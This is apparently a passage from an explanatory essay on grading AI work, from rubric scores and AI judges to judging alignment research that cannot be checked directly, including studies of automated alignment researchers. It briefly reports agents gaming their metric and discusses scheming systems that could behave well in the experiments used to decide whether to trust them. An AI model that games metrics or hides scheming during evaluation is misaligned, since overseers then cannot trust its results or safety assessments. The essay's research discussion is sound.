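where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and *s*ₖ its score. The total becomes zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them.

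Suppose a question shows a station clock and asks whether someone can still catch the 3:50 train. Reading the time correctly is essential and has a weight of 0.6, reaching the right conclusion is essential and has 0.3, and a clear explanation is additional and has 0.1. A response with the right time and conclusion but no explanation scores 0.9. A beautifully explained response with the wrong time scores 0. (Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores within each group of responses, which this example leaves out.)

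Training a model on three collections of image questions with rubric rewards gave average scores 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training it with rewards based only on the final answer. These questions had reference answers, so the result concerns scoring expected work in more detail.

### What a rubric misses

Rubrics for mathematical proofs show more clearly what happens to an unexpected method. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) presents ProofBench, a collection of 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. An AI model used the official solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. One problem, marked out of seven points, asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root.

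| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct | 2 |

The scheme allows for two known proofs of the last step, so it covers some alternative solutions. But a marker who followed it literally could give 0 to a complete proof that never mentions zero coefficients, and would give 3 points to an attempt that completed the first two steps and stopped. Scoring progress along the expected route is useful for incomplete attempts but misleading for a complete proof by another route.

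Ma and colleagues therefore told their human markers to use the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist, and to credit valid alternatives. They also tested AI graders with both a strict instruction to penalise any departure from the scheme and a flexible one that allowed them to match an alternative argument to equivalent steps. The table compares the AI scores with the experts' scores.

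| Grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Average bias, flexible | Average bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

The strict instruction lowered every grader's scores. This helped the two that were too generous and hurt o3, which was already well calibrated. Ma and colleagues infer that only a strong grader can make good use of the freedom to credit alternatives. However, the differences in average error are about as large as the margins of uncertainty. The averages also cover all the proofs, so they do not show how either instruction affected the grading of unusual ones.

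A better judge cannot make up for a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a strong judge applied its rubrics accurately during a model's training, yet judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

### Whether the rubric or the judge matters more

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that inexpensive models can grade as well as expensive ones if they have a good rubric. Six configurations of two AI models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six graded all the answers. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for only 0.2%. More expensive models gave much the same scores as cheaper ones.

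Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, so it would be 1 if all judges gave each answer the same score.

| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The judges depended almost entirely on the official answer. Without it, they gave higher scores and agreed less, except on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could apparently answer on their own.

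Ma and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions. In their experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the materials it was given, and the marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. With o3 as the grader, the average error was 1.68 points with neither, 1.33 with the reference solution, 1.07 with the marking scheme and 0.96 with both.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Many of Lin's questions have a short official answer, and comparing two short answers is easy for any recent model. A marking scheme shows how many points an incomplete attempt deserves, which a reference proof does not. Ma and colleagues also compared models of very different ability, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Grayzel's results fit this explanation. Given a reference solution, inexpensive judges agreed with people's pass-or-fail decisions about as often as leading models did, in one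 case at one hundredth of the cost. But the leading models were better at ranking proofs by quality.

Lin's result is less reassuring for new answers than it looks. If the judges' scores depend almost entirely on the official answer, a valid answer that contradicts it is likely to be marked wrong. No human marker scored the answers in this study, so if all the judges had rejected the same valid answer, that would have counted as perfect agreement.

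### Judging the whole result

The most flexible grader is an expert who judges the finished work as a whole. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work such as legal briefs and engineering designs, uses such experts. People from the relevant occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are about equally good. They have no list of required steps, so work that solves the problem in an unforeseen way can win.

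An expert's preference is weaker evidence than a check of correctness, because the expert may overlook a mistake in a polished document. Experts can also misjudge new ideas, as the grant experiment in an earlier section suggests.

AI models are cheaper graders, but they give scores that are too high when they grade holistically. When o3 graded proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme, its scores were 0.92 points too high on average. It gave one flawed proof full marks, judging its argument essentially correct. With the reference and scheme, it found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point out of 7.

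Developers can save expert time by using a loose automatic grader to choose which answers experts read. In the example that opened this section, such a grader passed 45 valid and 95 invalid answers. It is too inaccurate to make the final decision, but an expert who read only those 140 answers instead of all 1,000 could find 45 of the 50 valid ones. If each answer took half an hour, the work would fall from 500 hours to 70. The other five valid answers would be among the 860 the grader rejected, and an expert checking a random sample of those would have to read about 170 for each valid one found.

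## What can be done when no one can check the result, as in much alignment research?

When nobody can check a result directly, people can train AI systems on similar, checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over, or use AI systems to help human judges. Nobody has yet shown that either approach works on the hardest parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. A leading plan is to hand more and more of that research to AI agents, so someone will have to decide which of their results to trust.

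### Three classes of research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three classes according to how people evaluate it.

| Class | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a precise measurement improved | Reducing a model's errors in predicting text |
| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematical checks | Finding out how a training method changes a model's behaviour |
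| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Working out how a future AI system might become dangerous |

Carlsmith expects evaluation to get harder from the top of the table to the bottom. In the first class, a program can score the results. In normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists still have a good record of reaching agreement, which he credits to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Disputes are harder to settle in fields with less of either, such as economics.

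In conceptual research, people think and argue, but no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements can last for centuries. He worries that people will be unable to tell how good AI systems' work in these areas is. He doesn't conclude that the work will be bad, and he already finds AI systems useful for discussing philosophy.

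Carlsmith counts much but not all alignment research as normal science. Plans for controlling systems that don't exist yet are conceptual, and so is part of any judgement that a system is safe. Conceptual questions can also become testable. Researchers once had only arguments about whether AI systems might deceive their developers, but they can now test some of those arguments on real models. It matters most whether a test is available before someone has to act on the answer.

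A new idea's chances also depend on the class of problem. A strange method gets credit if it improves the metric, but a strange conceptual argument can be judged only by its readers, and reviewers in the grant competition described earlier gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

### Wentworth's objection

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that normal science already depends on conceptual judgement. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would presumably give the same two numbers, so someone has to think of a mistaken assumption that could explain the difference before anyone can test it. Wentworth believes the 1-millisecond figure is the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between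 two cells, mostly by drifting away, and that the people who reported it wrongly assumed the chemical was being reabsorbed.

Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by the tools for evaluating it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. If an AI system proposed Wentworth's explanation of the two figures, biologists could probably test that too.

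Wentworth objected that when an AI system points out an idea missing from a paper, a reviewer can usually check the point, but when it reports that nothing is missing, the reviewer has nothing to check. Carlsmith thought this was much like asking a system for a better model design, where people can test each suggestion without knowing whether a better one exists. The two requests do seem similarly difficult, but overlooking a better design wastes some computing power, while overlooking a flaw in a safety argument could lead people to release a dangerous system.

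Wentworth also argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that research fields select for work whose progress is easy to show. He imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, one of the methods described below, and produces some small but tangible results. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he stays in the field, even though nobody can easily measure whether his results help with the problem that matters.

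The funders judge researchers by visible output, and a field funded this way will fill up with people like Bob even if everyone is honest. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on. He assumes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems, and links to other posts for that argument. The story therefore explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that alignment research has.

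### Safety judgements from indirect evidence

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine what could happen if AI agents did most alignment research. In their model, each generation of agents helps people study the next one. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be disastrously wrong.

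Alignment is hard to check partly because a direct test would give a possibly dangerous system a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on other models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what these proxies reveal about the real system, and human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks like this.

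Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people start with even odds that an agent is safe rather than scheming, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is safe become 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is scheming. But if all ten rely on the same assumption and would all be right or wrong together, they count as only one study. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 33%. Real studies will fall somewhere in between, and it may be hard to know where, since agents with the same training can share mistakes that nobody has noticed.

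Other sciences have similar problems but can correct their errors over time. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Their mistake did no serious harm in the meantime. But an overconfident assessment of a powerful AI system could lead people to release it before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents will need to do these tasks reliably the first time.

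They also expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and their mistakes may not resemble the ones reviewers are used to.

The argument shows how an assessment could fail but doesn't estimate how likely that is. It is weaker if a bad system would give some warning before doing serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning. They worry that this may no longer hold for systems that surpass people.

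### A valid solution that reviewers cannot follow

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about accepting wrong results. But they also mention that a solution for very advanced AI might rely on concepts that people don't have, and that whole scientific fields have rejected well-supported ideas. A reviewer who can't follow an argument can neither find its errors nor confirm that it has none.

Rejecting safety arguments that a reviewer can't follow may be sensible. Suppose that wrongly trusting an argument does 99 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. The reviewer should then accept an argument only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Hardly any argument that the reviewer can't follow will meet that standard, so a careful reviewer will reject nearly all the valid ones too.

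This policy still has drawbacks. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that research finds no solution, because people would at least know that they had failed. But after a false rejection, people could believe that no solution exists when an agent has already given them one. They might then wait for years, or settle for a weaker method that they understand.

If the verdicts are also used as rewards, agents will learn to stop proposing such solutions. Reviewers could mark these arguments "undecided" and leave them out of training, which would avoid penalizing the valid ones. But an agent would then do better with a wrong argument that nobody understands than with one that a reviewer can refute, so training could encourage obscure arguments. Training agents to explain themselves clearly avoids that problem, but doesn't help with a solution that nobody knows how to explain.

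### Automated research on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers in 2026, both of which gave the agents a number to improve. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April), asked agents to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system smarter than its supervisors. In the main task, the strong model had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot responses, using only the weak model's unreliable labels.

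The metric was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (best student − weak teacher),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the "best student" is the strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best student 80% and the trained student 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents had some advantages, since they worked far more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. But the researchers also tested the methods on new tasks.

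| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

The coding score of 0.47 was still about double the human baseline. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the method gained only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Wen and colleagues had expected some of the successful methods to fail. One of these, which they call "alien", checks whether training examples that the strong model represents similarly inside itself have the same weak label. It then trains on the half of the examples whose labels seem to fit best. It had a PGR of 0.75. A reviewer who judged proposals by how promising they sounded might have turned it down, but it scored well on the metric because the student improved.

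The researchers could calculate PGR only because they already had the correct labels, which they needed to measure the student's accuracy and to know how well the best student would do. PGR can't be calculated for a question that nobody can answer. It also doesn't measure whether a method is efficient or suits a company's existing systems, or whether anyone understands it.

### Automated repairs for ten alignment failures

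The August study used problems closer to those an AI developer faces. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Each failure had three to five benchmark scores. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which rewards progress on all the scores at once. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two scores and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

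The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In separate audits, another AI system invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, and the agents' methods reduced it in almost every case. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. The gains did not carry over in this way when agents had only one benchmark to improve.

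For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the highest scoring of about 150, so some of its lead may be luck. In another experiment, starting the agents from the human ideas made no clear difference to their results.

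The agents mostly followed established work. For example, 98% of their methods for addressing the tendency to agree with users took the same basic approach. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The benchmark scores were as good or better, but the audit results were much better for one failure and worse for the other, so novelty again did not reliably indicate whether a method worked.

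The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version had an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was working to improve that same score, so its result may look better than it is.

The metric leaves out a good deal. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still qualified because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. And an agent can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, including any misbehaviour nobody has noticed yet.

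Some agents in both studies gamed the metric, though the researchers say this does not explain their main results. The studies are good evidence that judging methods by a measured outcome can let unexpected ones succeed. But people first had to choose the problem and build the measurement, and Anthropic describes the April problem as unusually well suited to automation. The company also suggests that evaluating research could replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck.

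### Generalisation from checkable tasks

If a problem has no such measurement, developers can train a system on a related task that does. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest. People can't easily grade the design, but they can train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and check its predictions against the actual results. The system might then learn enough about honesty to design better tests.

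Such training can only be as good as the tests it uses. If the tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, a system can predict their results perfectly without learning anything about those kinds. People also can't measure whether the skill has carried over to the harder task, because they can't grade that task.

Carlsmith proposes to study this step by step. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they could train a system only on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a system trained on both levels they can grade will also do well on level 3. However, a system might have learned to give answers that look right to its graders. Such a system would answer correctly at levels 1 and 2, where graders can recognise a correct answer, but it could give convincing wrong answers at level 3, and the earlier tests would not have revealed this.

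The system can recognise a correct answer that its overseers would not have produced only if it has learned what makes answers correct, in a way that still works for unfamiliar concepts. The overseers also need enough evidence of this to trust the system's judgement over their own impression. Imitating a human expert would not be enough, because a perfect imitation of a researcher would presumably reject whatever that researcher would reject.

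Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on completed research too recent to be in a system's training data. Both provide a known answer to compare with the system's verdict. The same tests could measure false rejections if they included correct results that had surprised experts at the time.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for helping people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides who is right. Ideally, the person has to examine only the step the systems disagree about, even though the full argument may be very long. In recursive reward modelling, people first train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use the assistants to help them evaluate harder tasks, and repeat the process.

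Both methods assume that people can break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They also argue that a safety assessment must combine uncertain verdicts that may share the same mistakes, and that existing methods have no good way to do this.

Breaking an argument into steps can also increase false rejections. Suppose a valid argument has 20 steps, a judge accepts 95% of correct steps, and the judge's errors are independent. If the judge has to accept every step, the argument passes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Debate reduces this problem because the judge rules on one disputed step. But an opponent trained to win will attack the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. If one step uses a new concept and judges accept it only 30% of the time, the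 argument may pass no more than 30% of the time.

A valid but unfamiliar answer can therefore succeed only if its defender can explain every disputed step in terms the judge understands. This is plausible for a long proof made of ordinary steps, even if no person would have thought of it, but less plausible for an idea that takes years of study to understand. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work and heard AI systems debate it. Human physicists might be in the same position when judging superhuman physics.

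### Whether checkable research can make the rest checkable

Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, partly because his first goal is only to get AI systems that are as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Work at that level should be much easier to oversee than superhuman work. He thinks people could probably reach this goal mainly through the kind of experiments they already do. These systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, generalisation and the inner workings of models, which would help people decide when to trust AI systems on conceptual questions.

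The August study supports this view, since it suggests that agents can already do useful experimental work on known failures. Wen and colleagues also report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them, so people may be able to verify much that they would not have invented. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into the problem whether or not they care about alignment, because businesses also need ways to evaluate AI work in medicine, engineering and software.

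The pessimistic case is that all these experiments would take place where someone already knows the answer. More of them can improve a method for judging familiar work without showing that it can be trusted on unfamiliar work. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress so far, despite considerable effort, on training agents to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Commercial pressure may help less than Carlsmith hopes, because a business can often wait to see whether a product works, but there may be no second attempt after a mistaken safety assessment. If Wentworth is right about how fields select their work, cheap automated research could also produce many more measurable results on the easier problems without advancing the hard ones.

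Carlsmith accepts some of these points. He warns that solutions from other sciences could arrive too late, and that a scheming system could behave well in the experiments people use to decide whether to trust it. For this reason he is more hopeful about using such systems for research that people can test than for conceptual work. He also argues that even if developers succeed in automating alignment research, they may need to develop more capable systems more slowly to leave enough time for it.
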